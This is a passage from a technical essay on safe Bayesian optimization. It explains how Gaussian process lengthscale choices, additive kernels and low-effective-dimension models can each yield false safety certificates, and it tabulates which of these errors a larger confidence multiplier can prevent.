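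For sharper features, there may be no correction. The squared-exponential function space with a lengthscale of 2.5 contains no Gaussian-shaped pit narrower than about 1.8, which is more than the cube's side length, so no finite B is valid over the whole cube for a narrower pit.

The √D rule doesn't determine which lengthscale is safe, because it leaves a constant factor open. Like Hvarfner and colleagues, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) scale their prior with √D in *Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods*, but their prior's most likely lengthscale is 30 times shorter. Their optimizer still outperformed TuRBO, a leading trust-region method. In a safe search with fixed lengthscales and the same β, this difference would change the reach of every certificate by a factor of 30.

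### Compared with additivity and low effective dimension

Assuming too much smoothness can also cause errors on g = 1 − 2x₁x₂, the function that the additive model got wrong. After noiseless trials at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.42 at the unsafe corner. Increasing the lengthscale to 2.5 gives a prediction of 0.99 there, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a lower bound of 0.70. The ordinary kernel then leads to the same mistake as the additive one, even though it can represent interactions of every order.

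But the ordinary kernel, unlike the additive one, leaves some uncertainty at the corner. The standard deviation there stays at 0.15 no matter how many trials are run along the axes, and a B of about 13.5 would be enough to prevent the false certificate.

| Assumption about g | A function it excludes | Where a false certificate can appear | Can a larger B prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order additivity | 1 − 2x₁x₂ | Untried combinations, even far from every trial | No |
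| Low effective dimension, with pooled trials | 1 − x₃², if the model omits x₃ | Settings with untested values of the omitted parameters | No |
| Long lengthscales with a small B | A steep drop in any direction | Anywhere within the longer reach of past trials | Yes, on a finite grid, but B may have to be very large |

Additivity allows each parameter to have a steep effect of its own, and low effective dimension allows steep changes along the important directions. Long lengthscales rule out steep changes in every direction but permit weak interactions among all the parameters. The safest assumption depends on the machine. An engineer who knows that two control loops barely affect each other has reason to use an additive kernel, while one who knows only that the response changes gradually has more reason to use a long lengthscale.

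### Lengthscales fitted near the seed

The successful optimizers keep refitting their lengthscales, which is especially risky for g. Suppose every trial near the seed has measured exactly 1. The marginal likelihood is then highest in the limit of an infinite lengthscale, regardless of the number or location of the trials, because a constant function explains the data best. In that limit, with an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.1, two such trials reduce the posterior standard deviation to 0.07 everywhere. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.85 throughout the cube, so the algorithm certifies every setting as safe.

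A prior keeps the fitted lengthscale finite, but it can't make up for having too few measurements to determine the true one. Papenmeier and colleagues fitted a model to a 1,000-dimensional function whose true lengthscale was 0.5. With a single measurement, the fitted lengthscale was the prior's most likely value, which would be about 6.5 for the prior of Hvarfner and colleagues. Without a prior, the fitted lengthscales varied widely when there were few measurements of a 50-dimensional function.

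Hvarfner and colleagues note a related effect in ordinary optimization. If a fitted lengthscale is very long, points on the far boundary of the cube appear strongly correlated with existing data and have low predicted variance. An optimizer may waste trials there. A safe search would certify those points as safe if the predicted g were high enough.

The score that Yun and colleagues use to choose kernels penalizes overconfidence more directly than the marginal likelihood does. But like any check that uses only safe trials, it can miss a drop outside the certified set.

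An engineer can still fit long lengthscales to f and fix a more conservative kernel for g in advance. The vanilla method then improves the choice of trials inside the certified set but does not enlarge it.
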